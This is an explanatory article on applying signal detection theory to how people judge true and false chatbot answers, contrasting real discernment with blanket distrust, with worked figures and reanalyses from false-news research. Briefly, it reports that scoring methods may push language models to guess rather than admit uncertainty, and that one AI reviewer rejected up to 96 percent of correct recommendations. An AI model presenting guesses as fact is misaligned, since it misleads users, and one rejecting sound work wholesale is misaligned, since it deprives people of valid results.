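# Measuring whether people can tell true AI answers from false ones, or only distrust them all

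## Why counting rejected false answers is not enough

In AI research, a hallucination is a false or fabricated statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, write by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next, which can produce plausible but false sentences. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, distinguishes these errors from most human misinformation because nobody intends them and they don't come from a mistaken belief. In February 2025, for example, Google's AI-written search summaries repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. An Air Canada chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and lawyers have filed court papers citing nonexistent cases.

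Some researchers define hallucination more broadly. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) include any plausible output that is unfaithful to the relevant source, policy or evidence, such as a shop's chatbot misstating the shop's refund rules. Newer models do better on some tasks, but Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, still describe hallucination as a persistent problem in the best models, partly because common scoring methods may encourage models to guess rather than express uncertainty. Some false answers therefore reach users, who have to notice them. A small number of experiments have tested how well people do this.

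### How a detection study runs

In a typical study, people read a mix of true and false AI answers and judge each one. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a public collection of general-knowledge questions, and had the model GPT-3.5 write three answers to each: one correct, one with a subtle fabrication and one with a gross fabrication. They checked the correct answers against other sources. In one example, the correct answer gave a colour as white, the subtle fabrication said pale violet, and the gross one said brilliant neon green and mentioned a secret that space agencies were guarding.

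Each of the 419 participants read 18 answers in random order, six of each kind, and rated each one from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). No participant saw the same question twice, but across participants every question appeared in all three versions. Differences in topic therefore cannot explain why people rated true answers higher than false ones.

The researchers counted a rating of 1 or 2 as correct for a false answer and a 4 or 5 as correct for a true one. A 3, "unsure", never counted as correct. By this measure, participants caught 53 percent of the gross fabrications and 29 percent of the subtle ones, and recognised 72 percent of the true answers as accurate.

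Other studies also mix true and false answers but measure a different response. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave participants six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, three of them right and three wrong. Participants could look things up elsewhere before they chose. The researchers recorded whether each final choice matched the chatbot's answer, but didn't ask participants to rate the answer's accuracy. "Rejection" here means either judging an answer false or deciding not to follow it, and a person can do one without the other.

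### The four outcomes

An answer is either true or false, and the user either rejects it or accepts it. That leaves four possible outcomes.

| | User rejects the answer | User accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is false** | Hit | Miss |
| **Answer is true** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The names come from signal detection theory, a framework that statisticians and experimental psychologists worked out in the early 1950s for observers who must decide, on noisy evidence, whether a signal is present. (Its usual name for the last cell is "correct rejection", since the observer rightly reports that there is no signal. For a user who has just accepted a true answer that name is more confusing than helpful.)

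Three proportions follow from the table:

- The hit rate is the share of false answers that the user rejects: hits divided by hits plus misses.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of true answers that the user rejects: false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct acceptances.
- The base rate of error is the share of all the answers a person meets that are false.

The hit rate uses only the top row, so a researcher could compute it without showing anyone a true answer. Because the false-alarm rate uses only the bottom row, neither rate can be calculated from the other.

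In an experiment, the researcher chooses the base rate, which is the share of answers that are false. Two thirds were false in the 2024 study and in *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), where each participant judged three true answers and six false ones. Half were false in the chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues. These proportions give each participant enough answers of each kind for the statistical analysis, but they need not match what people see in daily use.

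In the 2024 results, the hit rate for subtle fabrications was only 29 percent. How poor that is depends on how often the same people rejected true answers. They rated 72 percent of true answers as accurate, so the false-alarm rate was at most 28 percent. The exact rate is unclear because the remaining ratings include both rejections and "unsure". If nearly all of them were rejections, participants rejected subtle fabrications hardly more often than true answers, but if most were "unsure", the 29 percent hit rate reflects some real skill. The average ratings support the second interpretation, at 3.99 for true answers and 3.21 for subtle fabrications.

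The following sections treat false answers as what people must detect, so a hit is a false answer they reject. Some papers define hits differently. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies people who receive recommendations from an AI system, and counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* (Batailler, Brannon and colleagues) uses both conventions. In the text, correctly classifying a fake story is an example of a hit, but the formula illustrates the hit rate with real stories that people judge to be real.

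If a paper counts accepting a true item as a hit, 100 percent minus its hit rate is the false-alarm rate as defined here, and 100 percent minus its false-alarm rate is the hit rate. A reader who doesn't notice the different definition will mistake more trust for more vigilance.

### Two users with the same score

In a made-up example, Ana and Ben each ask a chatbot 100 questions and get the same 100 answers. Twenty of the answers are false, so the base rate of error is 20 percent.

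| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| False answers rejected (of 20) | 16 | 16 |
| False answers accepted | 4 | 4 |
| True answers rejected (of 80) | 8 | 64 |
| True answers accepted | 72 | 16 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 80% |

If a study reports only how many false answers people reject, Ana and Ben both score 16 out of 20. But Ana accepts 72 of the 80 true answers, while Ben accepts only 16. He has rejected four fifths of the chatbot's correct information, and must find it elsewhere or do without it.

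Ben's rejections do not make the answers he accepts any more reliable. He accepts 20 answers, and four of them are false, which is one in five, the same proportion he started with. Someone who rejected four in five answers at random, without reading any of them, would, on average, get the same result. Ana accepts 76 answers, and four of them are false, so her rejections reduced the proportion to about one in nineteen.

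Ben is an extreme case, but real people can come close to him. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as spotting skin cancer, deepfakes and false headlines. In about a third of cases, the person's initial judgment and the AI system's advice disagreed. When the advice was wrong, people stuck to their own judgment 80 percent of the time, the same hit rate as Ana's and Ben's. When the advice was right, they adopted it only 34 percent of the time, which is a false-alarm rate of 66 percent. The advice in these disagreements was also right more often than wrong, so out of every 100 cases overall, people rejected roughly 10 wrong recommendations and 14 right ones.

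Those figures leave out the cases where person and system agreed from the start, so they overstate how much good advice people refuse in general. They also come from classification tasks, where people have their own view to defend, while a user who asks a chatbot something often has none. Still, anyone who saw only the 80 percent figure would have called these people careful, when they were mostly being stubborn. AI reviewers can show the same pattern. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that AI models caught at least 99 percent of planted errors, but one model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58 to 96 percent as the account of the work behind each recommendation grew more detailed.

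Batailler and colleagues point out that a reader may correctly label a fake news story because she can tell fake from real, or because she calls every story fake. Counting the fake stories she labels correctly can't separate these two explanations, which call for opposite responses. Similarly, a warning or training course might help people tell true answers from false ones, or it might make them distrust everything, including true answers. A study that counts only rejected false answers could report either result as success.

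Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies of how people deal with AI output, most of which involve errors, and list the behaviour each study measured. Several entries mention only responses to wrong output: whether users accepted an incorrect prediction, relied on an incorrect answer, or adopted a reply that an AI-generated persona had made up. Only one entry lists signal-detection measures. The table can omit some of what a study measured, however. For one experiment on explanations, it lists reliance on incorrect answers and users' follow-up questions but not reliance on correct answers, although the text of the review reports that explanations could increase reliance on both.

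*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible misinformation in the model's responses in every task and defined overreliance as the extent to which it influenced what participants finally submitted. This is a good measure of how much false content gets through, but not of whether participants can tell true content from false, since a participant who ignored the model altogether would get the best possible score. Yazan and colleagues make a related criticism of an experiment on medical questions by Kim and colleagues (2024), which left out the rejection of correct answers. They consider rejecting a correct answer an understudied error, and potentially no less harmful than believing a false one.

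Overall accuracy, the share of all judgments that are right, counts true answers too, but it depends on the mix of true and false answers, which the researcher chooses. It separates the two users here, with 88 right judgments for Ana and 32 for Ben. However, a third person who accepted all 100 answers unread would score 80, and if 80 of the 100 answers were false, Ben would score 68 without changing his habits. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate, reported side by side, do not depend on the mix. Signal detection theory uses them to calculate d′, which measures how well a person tells false answers from true ones, and the criterion c, which measures how ready the person is to reject any answer.

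## Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory splits the judgment of an answer into two steps. The reader forms an impression of how false the answer seems, then decides whether that impression is strong enough to reject it. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder whenever a child scores 10 or more on a behaviour checklist. The score is the evidence and 10 is the threshold. A colleague who had the same information about each child but used a threshold of 8 would diagnose more of the children who have the disorder, and also more of those who don't.

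Someone reading a chatbot's answer works with a similar score, except that nobody else can see it.

### Impressions and thresholds

A true answer can seem suspicious because the fact is surprising or the reader is tired, and a false answer can seem fine because it is close to the truth. Suppose a researcher could measure how false each answer seemed, for hundreds of true answers and hundreds of false ones, and plot how often each level occurred. In the simplest version of the theory, the plot shows two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The curve for false answers is further to the right because they seem more false on average.

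The threshold is a vertical line through both curves, and the reader rejects every answer whose impression falls to the right of it. The hit rate is the share of the false-answer curve to the right of the line, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the true-answer curve to the right of it. Moving the line left raises both rates, and moving it right lowers both. The reader can catch more false answers while rejecting fewer true ones only if the curves overlap less, which means her impressions of true and false answers must differ more.

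In signal detection theory, true answers and false answers each have a distribution of how false they seem to a person, who rejects any answer above some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, and response bias is the position of the threshold. Blanket skepticism lowers the threshold without moving the distributions, so the person rejects more true answers as well as more false ones.

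### Calculating d′ and c

Researchers can't observe the impressions, but they can work back to the curves from the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve, with centre 0 and standard deviation 1, that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area is to the left of the centre, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 percent is to the left of the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets have a function for calculating z.

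Suppose a reader rejects 60 percent of false answers and 20 percent of true ones. Her threshold for rejection lies 0.84 standard deviations above the centre of the true-answer curve, because only 20 percent of true answers seem false enough to pass it. It lies 0.25 standard deviations below the centre of the false-answer curve, because 60 percent of false answers pass it. The distance between the centres, d′, is therefore about 1.10 standard deviations. The criterion c measures how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the centres. Hers is about 0.29 standard deviations above the midpoint, a mild lean towards accepting answers.

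A d′ of 0 means that the reader can't tell true answers from false ones, and d′ has no upper limit. Negative values can arise by chance or when people mix up the response buttons. Ana and Ben, the two invented users in the previous section, both caught 80 percent of false answers. Ana has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. Ben has a d′ of 0 and a c of −0.84, so his high hit rate comes entirely from his readiness to reject answers.

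*Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* counts accepting a true item as a hit. This does not change d′, so that study's median values of 0.25 to 0.40 are comparable with those here, but it reverses the sign of c. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors drop the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses the sign again.

### Moving only the threshold

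Suppose the same reader sees a warning that chatbots make mistakes and moves her threshold to the midpoint, where c is 0. Her d′ stays at 1.10, but her hit rate rises from 60 to about 71 percent and her false-alarm rate from 20 to about 29 percent. For every 100 false and 100 true answers, she catches about 11 more false ones and wrongly rejects about 9 more true ones.

If she had instead learned to recognise false answers, she might have rejected the same 71 percent of them while still rejecting only 20 percent of the true ones, and her d′ would have risen to about 1.4.

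Every row in the following table describes a reader with a d′ of 1.10.

| Criterion c | False answers rejected | True answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 33% | 6% |
| 0.29 | 60% | 20% |
| 0 | 71% | 29% |
| −0.50 | 85% | 48% |
| −1.00 | 94% | 67% |

The last reader catches nearly all the false answers but has no more skill than the first. Many discernment scores in effect subtract one rate from the other, but this doesn't fully remove the influence of the threshold. The difference is 40 points in the second row, 42 in the third and 37 in the fourth. A c of 0 is also not necessarily the best threshold, since the best one depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

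Other fields have long had to separate sensitivity from response bias. Stanislaw and Todorov note that hypnosis sometimes helps people recall more but also increases false memories, so hypnotised people may just be more willing to report memories they are unsure about. Quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty has changed. The remedies for that would fail if the inspectors were losing the ability to see the faults. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a reanalysis of studies of Bad News, an online game meant to teach people how false news works. In all but two cases, playing it made people more likely to call headlines false but no better at telling which ones were false.

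Older studies often report response bias as β (beta) instead of c. β is the ratio of the heights of the two curves at the threshold. For the 60/20 reader it is about 1.38, which means that a false answer is 1.38 times as likely as a true one to produce an impression exactly as strong as her threshold. β also depends on d′. If her d′ doubled while c stayed at 0.29, β would rise to about 1.9, although the threshold would be just as far from the midpoint. Many researchers prefer c for this reason.

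### The ROC curve and confidence ratings

Each pair of rates is a point on a graph with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side. The five rows of the table lie on one curve, which runs from the bottom left corner, where the reader rejects nothing, to the top right, where she rejects everything. This is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for a d′ of 1.10. A reader moves along her curve when her threshold changes, but if she becomes more sensitive, she moves to a different curve, closer to the top left corner, where she would reject every false answer and no true ones. Someone who can't tell true from false, such as Ben, is on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right.

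The area under the curve summarises sensitivity in one number. It is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for perfect performance. It also has a concrete meaning, which Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, trace to a result that Green published in 1964. If a reader saw one true and one false answer side by side and had to pick the false one, the area is the proportion of pairs she would get right. This holds whatever the shape of the curves. If they are bell curves of equal width, the area can also be worked out from d′:

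area = Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ, the inverse of z, turns a position back into a proportion. The reader with a d′ of 1.10 has an area of 0.78, so she would pick the false answer in 78 of 100 such pairs.

Yes-or-no judgments give only one point on the curve, and the researcher has to assume the rest. Rating each answer on a five-point scale, from "certainly false" to "certainly true", can give four points. The researcher first counts only the lowest rating as a rejection, then the lowest two, then the lowest three, then the lowest four. Each count gives a pair of rates, as if the participant had used a different threshold. The first four rows of the table could come from one person's ratings in a single session.

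Joining those four points with straight lines gives an area of 0.76, which is slightly too low because the true curve bulges above the lines. Researchers therefore usually fit a smooth curve.

Ratings could also fill the gap left by the "unsure" answers in the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues. The hit rate for subtle fabrications is 29 percent if "unsure" counts as acceptance, and the false-alarm rate is 28 percent if it counts as rejection, but the false-alarm rate is missing in the first case and the hit rate in the second. The share of each kind of answer that received each rating would supply both missing rates, and so two points on the curve.

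### When false answers vary more than true ones

The formula for d′ assumes that the two curves are equally wide. For AI answers, impressions of false answers may be more spread out than impressions of true ones, because some fabrications are absurd and others differ from the truth by a single word.

When the two distributions have unequal widths, a change of threshold alone can look like a change in skill. Suppose that impressions of true answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and impressions of false answers have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A reader with a threshold of 1 rejects 63 percent of false answers and 16 percent of true ones, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.33. After a warning, she lowers the threshold to 0 and rejects 84 percent of false answers and 50 percent of true ones, which gives a d′ of 1.00. A researcher would conclude that the warning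 had damaged her ability to tell true from false, although only her threshold changed.

A single pair of rates can't show whether the curves for true and false answers are equally wide, but ratings can. The researcher converts the rates at each rating cutoff to z scores and plots the scores for false answers against those for true ones. If both curves are bell-shaped, the points fall on a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation for true answers divided by the standard deviation for false ones, so equal widths give a slope of 1. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, found that straight lines fitted data from psychology experiments and practical diagnosis well, but their slopes varied.

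With the slope s, the researcher can use a measure that allows for unequal widths:

dₐ = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

In the example, s is two thirds, and dₐ is 1.18 both before and after the warning. When the widths are equal, s is 1 and dₐ equals d′.

### Rates of 0 and 100 percent

A participant who rejects none of the true answers has a false-alarm rate of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. A hit rate of 100 percent causes a similar problem, because z(1) is plus infinity. These extreme rates are common when each person judges only a few answers. In *Catch Me if You Search*, for example, anyone who accepted all three true answers had a false-alarm rate of 0.

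Stanislaw and Todorov describe two common corrections for rejection rates of 0 or 1. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total number of answers, so 0 out of 3 becomes 0.5 out of 4. Its advocates recommend applying it to every participant, including those without extreme rates. The other correction replaces only the extreme rates, changing 0 to 0.5/n and 1 to (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of answers used to calculate the rate. It is more common, but it gives biased estimates of sensitivity and may work less well than the log-linear correction.

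With either correction, the highest possible d′ depends on the number of answers. A participant who rejected all six false answers and accepted all three true ones would get a d′ of about 2.6 with the log-linear correction and 2.35 with the other. A participant who judged 60 false and 30 true answers perfectly would get about 4.5 with the log-linear correction.

The effect can be large in real data. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, participants judged four true news items and two false ones. On average they identified 79 percent of the false items and 47 percent of the true ones, so they wrongly rejected 53 percent of the true items. The paper calls the 79 percent "sensitivity", which here is the usual medical term for a hit rate, not d′. Those averages imply a d′ of about 0.74 and a c of about −0.44, but the paper reports 0.33 and −0.23.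 The second repair would produce a gap of about this size, because with two false items it turns every perfect score into 75 percent. Both sets of figures show a lean towards rejection, but the reported estimate of skill is less than half the one implied by the averages, and the paper describes its values as approximate.

Pooling everyone's judgments before calculating the rates avoids infinite values, but if people use different thresholds, the percentages for the whole sample can understate how well its members tell true from false. For example, pooling equal numbers of judgments from the readers in the first and last rows of the table gives combined rates of 63 and 37 percent and a d′ of about 0.68, although each reader has a d′ of 1.10.

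### A′ and B″

Some researchers avoid d′ and c by using A′ ("A prime") for sensitivity and B″ ("B double prime") for response bias. When the hit rate is at least as high as the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

B″ = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)] / [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)]

Pollack and Norman proposed A′ in 1964 to estimate the area under the ROC curve from a single point. Any ROC curve of the usual shape that passes through the point for 60 and 20 percent has an area between 0.70 and 0.88 under it, and A′ is the midpoint, 0.79. B″ measures response bias from −1, an extreme lean towards rejecting, to 1, an extreme lean towards accepting, and is 0.20 for the same reader. Neither formula uses z, so rates of 0 and 1 seldom cause problems.

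These measures are popular in good part because researchers believe they also avoid assumptions about the shape of the curves. Macmillan and Creelman found 403 articles that cited the papers behind the measures and sampled 40. Of those, 28 used the measures to analyse data, and 25 of the 28 gave freedom from such assumptions as the reason.

Macmillan and Creelman show that A′ and B″ imply particular distributions of people's impressions, even though their inventors had none in mind. Any formula that combines a hit rate and a false-alarm rate into one sensitivity score will give some different pairs of rates the same score, and so treat them as equally skilled. Whether they are depends on the shape of the distributions. B″ is equivalent to β for a pair of logistic distributions, which look much like bell curves. A′ fits logistic distributions when sensitivity is low, but when sensitivity is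 high it fits rectangular ones, in which impressions are equally common across a range and never fall outside it. Real ROC data don't support the rectangular shape. Swets had argued more generally that no analysis of such data is free of a model.

Donaldson suggested in 1993 that A′ may estimate sensitivity better than d′ when the curves are bell-shaped but differ in width. In the example with unequal widths, the advantage is slight. When only the threshold moves, A′ falls from 0.83 to 0.77 and the area estimated from d′ falls from 0.83 to 0.76, while the true area stays at 0.80. Macmillan and Creelman recommend collecting enough points for a full ROC curve and measuring the area under it, which in practice means asking for ratings.

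### Sensitivity, calibration and confidence

People can be right about how often a chatbot errs without knowing which of its answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls knowing the average error rate calibration and telling wrong answers from right ones discrimination. The paper makes this distinction for language models, but it applies equally to their users. If a fifth of a chatbot's answers are false, a user who is 80 percent confident in every answer is perfectly calibrated but has a sensitivity of zero. A user who is 95 percent confident in every true answer and 85 percent confident in every false one is badly calibrated, because she trusts the false answers far too much. Her ratings still separate true answers from false ones perfectly, so the area under her ROC curve is 1.

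*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), a study led by Mark Steyvers, measured both sensitivity and bias. Participants read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with the models' usual explanations, and rated how confident they were that each answer was correct. The area under the ROC curve for these ratings was between 0.59 and 0.60, where guessing would give 0.50. If the curves for true and false answers are bell-shaped and equally wide, that is a d′ of roughly 0.32 to 0.37, about a third of the 60/20 reader's. Participants also generally overestimated how accurate the answers were, according to Steyvers's university, UC Irvine (2025).

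Overestimating the models' accuracy and having trouble telling true answers from false ones are separate problems, and fixing one need not fix the other. The area under the curve depends only on the order of a person's ratings, so a warning that lowered everyone's confidence in every answer by ten points could correct the overestimate and leave the area at 0.59. Participants would then have a more accurate view of the models overall but be no better at finding the false answers.

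People's confidence in their judgments is separate from both their sensitivity and their response bias. Ben could be certain each time he rejects an answer and still have a d′ of 0. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the same mathematics to language models' confidence in their own answers, which is a different question from whether users can tell which answers are false.

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, have proposed using signal detection theory to compare how much people trust a language model with how much it deserves trust. Their conference paper, *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025), focuses on work where mistakes have serious consequences, such as generating nuclear power. It describes two dangers, misusing unreliable models and failing to use reliable ones. These correspond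 to misses and false alarms, so the framework would account for the harm from too much distrust as well as too much trust.

Reliability in this sense is a property of a whole model, and even a reliable model gives some false answers. A plant operator could correctly judge that a model is reliable and then accept all its answers, including the false ones. An experiment would have to show each operator several reliable and several unreliable models to measure whether operators can tell the two kinds apart. Measuring whether they can find the false answers would require showing them true and false answers from the same model.

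## Discernment scores in research on false news

Psychologists who study false news faced this problem before researchers began testing people on chatbot answers. In a typical experiment, they show participants headlines or social media posts and ask how accurate each one seems. Some participants first get an intervention, such as a warning or a lesson, and the researchers check whether it changes the ratings. Many of these experiments used only false items or left the true ones out of the main analysis.

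Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, argue that researchers should judge an intervention on true and false items together, so that they don't mistake general distrust for skill. They also point out that rejecting a true report is itself harmful, since someone who rejects a report that a vaccine works will often conclude that it doesn't. And because true news is far more common than false news on social media, an intervention that lowers belief in both by the same amount can do more harm than good.

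To distinguish discernment from general distrust, some researchers who study false news show participants both true and false items and calculate a discernment score, which is the mean rating of the true items minus the mean rating of the false ones. This table gives invented figures for headlines rated from 1 (false) to 7 (true).

| | True headlines | False headlines | Discernment score |
|---|---|---|---|
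| No intervention | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Intervention A | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Intervention B | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Intervention C | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

A researcher who looked only at false headlines would call A and B successes and C a failure. A leaves the discernment score unchanged, while B and C raise it equally. But B lowers belief in all headlines and C raises it, so Guay and colleagues ask researchers to also report ratings for true and false headlines separately. They reanalysed seven recent studies and found interventions of type A, which lowered belief in false headlines without improving discernment.

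A discernment score that subtracts belief in false headlines from belief in true ones gives equal weight to believing a true headline and disbelieving a false one. Guay and colleagues accept that a researcher may want other weights, or may only care about reducing belief in false content, but they want the researcher to record that choice before the experiment starts.

### Lazy thinking and partisan bias

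Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, credit Batailler and colleagues with bringing signal detection theory into research on false news. Batailler and colleagues used it to reanalyse two experiments that Pennycook and Rand published in 2019. In those experiments, about 3,400 people rated real and false headlines, some favourable to Republicans and some to Democrats, and took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short measure of analytical thinking. People with higher test scores believed fewer of the false headlines, whichever party the headlines favoured. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people fall for false news more because they think lazily than because they are partisan.

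Batailler and colleagues pointed out that both explanations could be right. Careful thinking should raise d′, and partisanship should move the threshold, so that a Republican needs less evidence to accept a headline that flatters her party than one that embarrasses it. A third theory held that clever people use their skill to defend what they already believe. If so, the gap between the two thresholds should grow with test scores.

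People with higher test scores tended to have higher d′, and the scores accounted for about 2.6 percent of the variation in it. People were also more ready to reject headlines that went against their politics, whether true or false. This accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in c, a modest effect but the largest in the combined data. The gap between thresholds was no wider among people with high test scores, which counts against the third theory. It was also no narrower, so careful thinkers were as partisan as everyone else.

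High scorers also rejected very slightly more headlines of every kind, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two experiments. Researchers who analyzed only the false headlines would have counted this tendency as skill at telling true headlines from false ones.

The other reanalysis concerned the finding by Pennycook, Cannon and Rand in 2018 that people are more likely to believe a false headline if they have seen it before. In both experiments reanalysed, earlier exposure made people less ready to reject a headline, whether or not it was true. Batailler and colleagues also report that exposure reduced d′, but the evidence for this is thin. One experiment showed no such effect and the other showed a borderline one. The paper gives the combined result as p < .001, but its test statistic of −2.10 corresponds to a p value of about .04.

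Each participant judged too few headlines for individual ROC curves, so Batailler and colleagues had to reduce the four-point ratings to "real" or "fake". With so few, one odd headline can also distort the results.

In all four experiments, participants on average leaned towards rejecting headlines. Pfänder and Altay (2025) describe a similar pattern in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of news judgments. People rated true news as more accurate than false news, but they were better at recognising false items as false than true items as true.

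### How the score can rise without any gain in skill

When people only accept or reject each item, the discernment score is the share of true items they accept minus the share of false items they accept. That equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate:

H − F = Φ(d′/2 − c) − Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The discernment score still depends on the criterion c. For the previous section's reader, whose d′ is 1.10, the score is 0.27 when c is 1, 0.42 when c is 0 and 0.27 when c is −1.

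A warning that moved this reader's c from 1 to 0 would therefore raise her discernment score by 15 points without making her any better at telling true from false. If c stayed at 1, her d′ would have to rise to about 1.7 to produce the same gain. The same shift in someone who started with a c of 0 would lower the score by 15 points, and a researcher might report that the warning had damaged people's judgment.

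The score changes because the two rates move by different amounts. As c goes from 1 to 0, the reader rejects 38 more of every 100 false items but only 23 more of every 100 true ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham note that researchers have taken a large drop in belief in false news and a small drop in belief in true news as evidence that an intervention works specifically on false news. But a change of threshold alone can produce this pattern wherever the ROC curve is bowed.

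Research on police lineups went wrong in a similar way. Steblay and colleagues concluded in 2011 that witnesses do better when they see the people in a lineup one at a time rather than all together, because this reduced mistaken identifications proportionally more than correct ones. A year later, Mickes and colleagues drew ROC curves and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that seeing people one at a time had mainly made witnesses more cautious.

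Rating scales add another problem, because people use them differently. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023), Higham recalls moving from Canada, where the average essay mark was about 70 percent, to Britain, where it was closer to 62. He lowered his marks, although his opinion of the essays had not changed.

To see how much this matters, Higham and his co-authors modelled people who rate news on a seven-point scale. The curves for true and false items were always one standard deviation apart, so every simulated person was equally skilled.

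| Use of the seven-point scale | Mean rating of true items | Mean rating of false items | Discernment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings spread over the scale | 4.50 | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| Ratings pushed towards "false" | 2.75 | 1.56 | 1.18 |
| Mostly 1s and 7s | 5.09 | 2.91 | 2.18 |

The person who mostly gives 1s and 7s has more than twice the discernment score of the person who spreads the ratings out, so an intervention that only made people answer more emphatically would appear to improve discernment greatly. The area under the ROC curve, however, differs by only 0.019 between the three.

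The simple score still has advantages over d′. It doesn't assume bell curves, and it stays finite when a participant gets everything right. Guay and colleagues describe how to calculate it with an ordinary regression that uses every rating and accounts for similarities between ratings of the same headline or by the same person. Most readers will also find half a point on a seven-point scale easier to picture than a change in d′.

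A higher discernment score can also mean more accurate beliefs, even without a gain in skill. If half the items are false, the share of judgments a person gets right is (1 + H − F)/2, which rises with the score. When the warning lowers the trusting reader's c from 1 to 0, she goes from 63 to 71 percent right, although she is no better at telling true items from false ones. This benefit depends on the share of items that are false. If only one item in ten were false, the same change in c would lower her accuracy from 88 to 71 percent.

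Researchers can reasonably use the discernment score to measure whether people judged the items in an experiment more accurately, but not to claim that people learned to tell true from false. To support that claim, they need d′ or, better, the area under the ROC curve.

### The dispute over inoculation games

Judgments of Bad News, the online game mentioned in the previous section, have depended on this choice of measure. Its design draws on inoculation theory, which holds that exposure to weak manipulation can prepare people for stronger manipulation later, much as a vaccine does. The player spends about 15 minutes as a producer of false news, gaining followers with six techniques that include impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. A shorter game, Go Viral!, covers three techniques and deals only with Covid-19.

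Researchers tested the games by asking players to rate true and false posts on a seven-point scale before and after playing. Most studies also had a comparison group that played Tetris or did nothing. Going by average ratings, the researchers mostly concluded that the games help people spot misinformation.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five of these papers, with 17,867 participants, eight groups of players and five comparison groups. For each participant they calculated the area under the ROC curve and a measure of response bias, then compared the values before and after the game. The following table gives the average changes in standard deviations. (This is Cohen's d, a general measure of effect size, which has nothing to do with d′.)

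| | Change in skill (area under the curve) | Change in readiness to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Comparison groups | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Difference | 0.08 (p = .61) | 0.41 (p = .01) |

Players became clearly more inclined to reject both true and false posts. They got slightly better at telling the two apart, but did not improve significantly more than people who had played Tetris or no game.

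The paper's title overstates the evidence for this. The figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.22 to 0.38 for the difference in skill, so the games might have no effect on skill or might improve it modestly. The evidence that the games make people more suspicious is much stronger.

The two measures gave different results on the same data in an experiment with 1,216 players. The researchers reported that playing Bad News lowered ratings of false headlines more than ratings of true ones, and therefore improved discernment. Higham and colleagues reanalysed the ratings and found that the area under the curve had barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.83, while players had clearly become more ready to reject headlines.

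ROC analysis can still mislead when an experiment's true and false items are badly matched. In the largest dataset, with 13,564 players, the area under the curve rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but there was no comparison group, and participants judged only two true items and three false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think the true items were so obviously true that extra suspicion could hardly affect their ratings, whereas the false ones were ambiguous. If so, suspicion alone would widen the gap between the ratings of true and false items and increase the area under the curve.

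Players may have become readier to reject posts because they lowered their threshold for calling something false, or because both true and false posts began to seem more false to them while the threshold stayed the same. The second could easily happen if the games do teach people to notice emotional or polarising language, because reputable newspapers use it too. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using hit rates and false-alarm rates. False posts also outnumbered true ones in most of the studies, so players may have grown more suspicious just from taking the test. This can't explain the results for Go Viral!, whose study used equal numbers of each.

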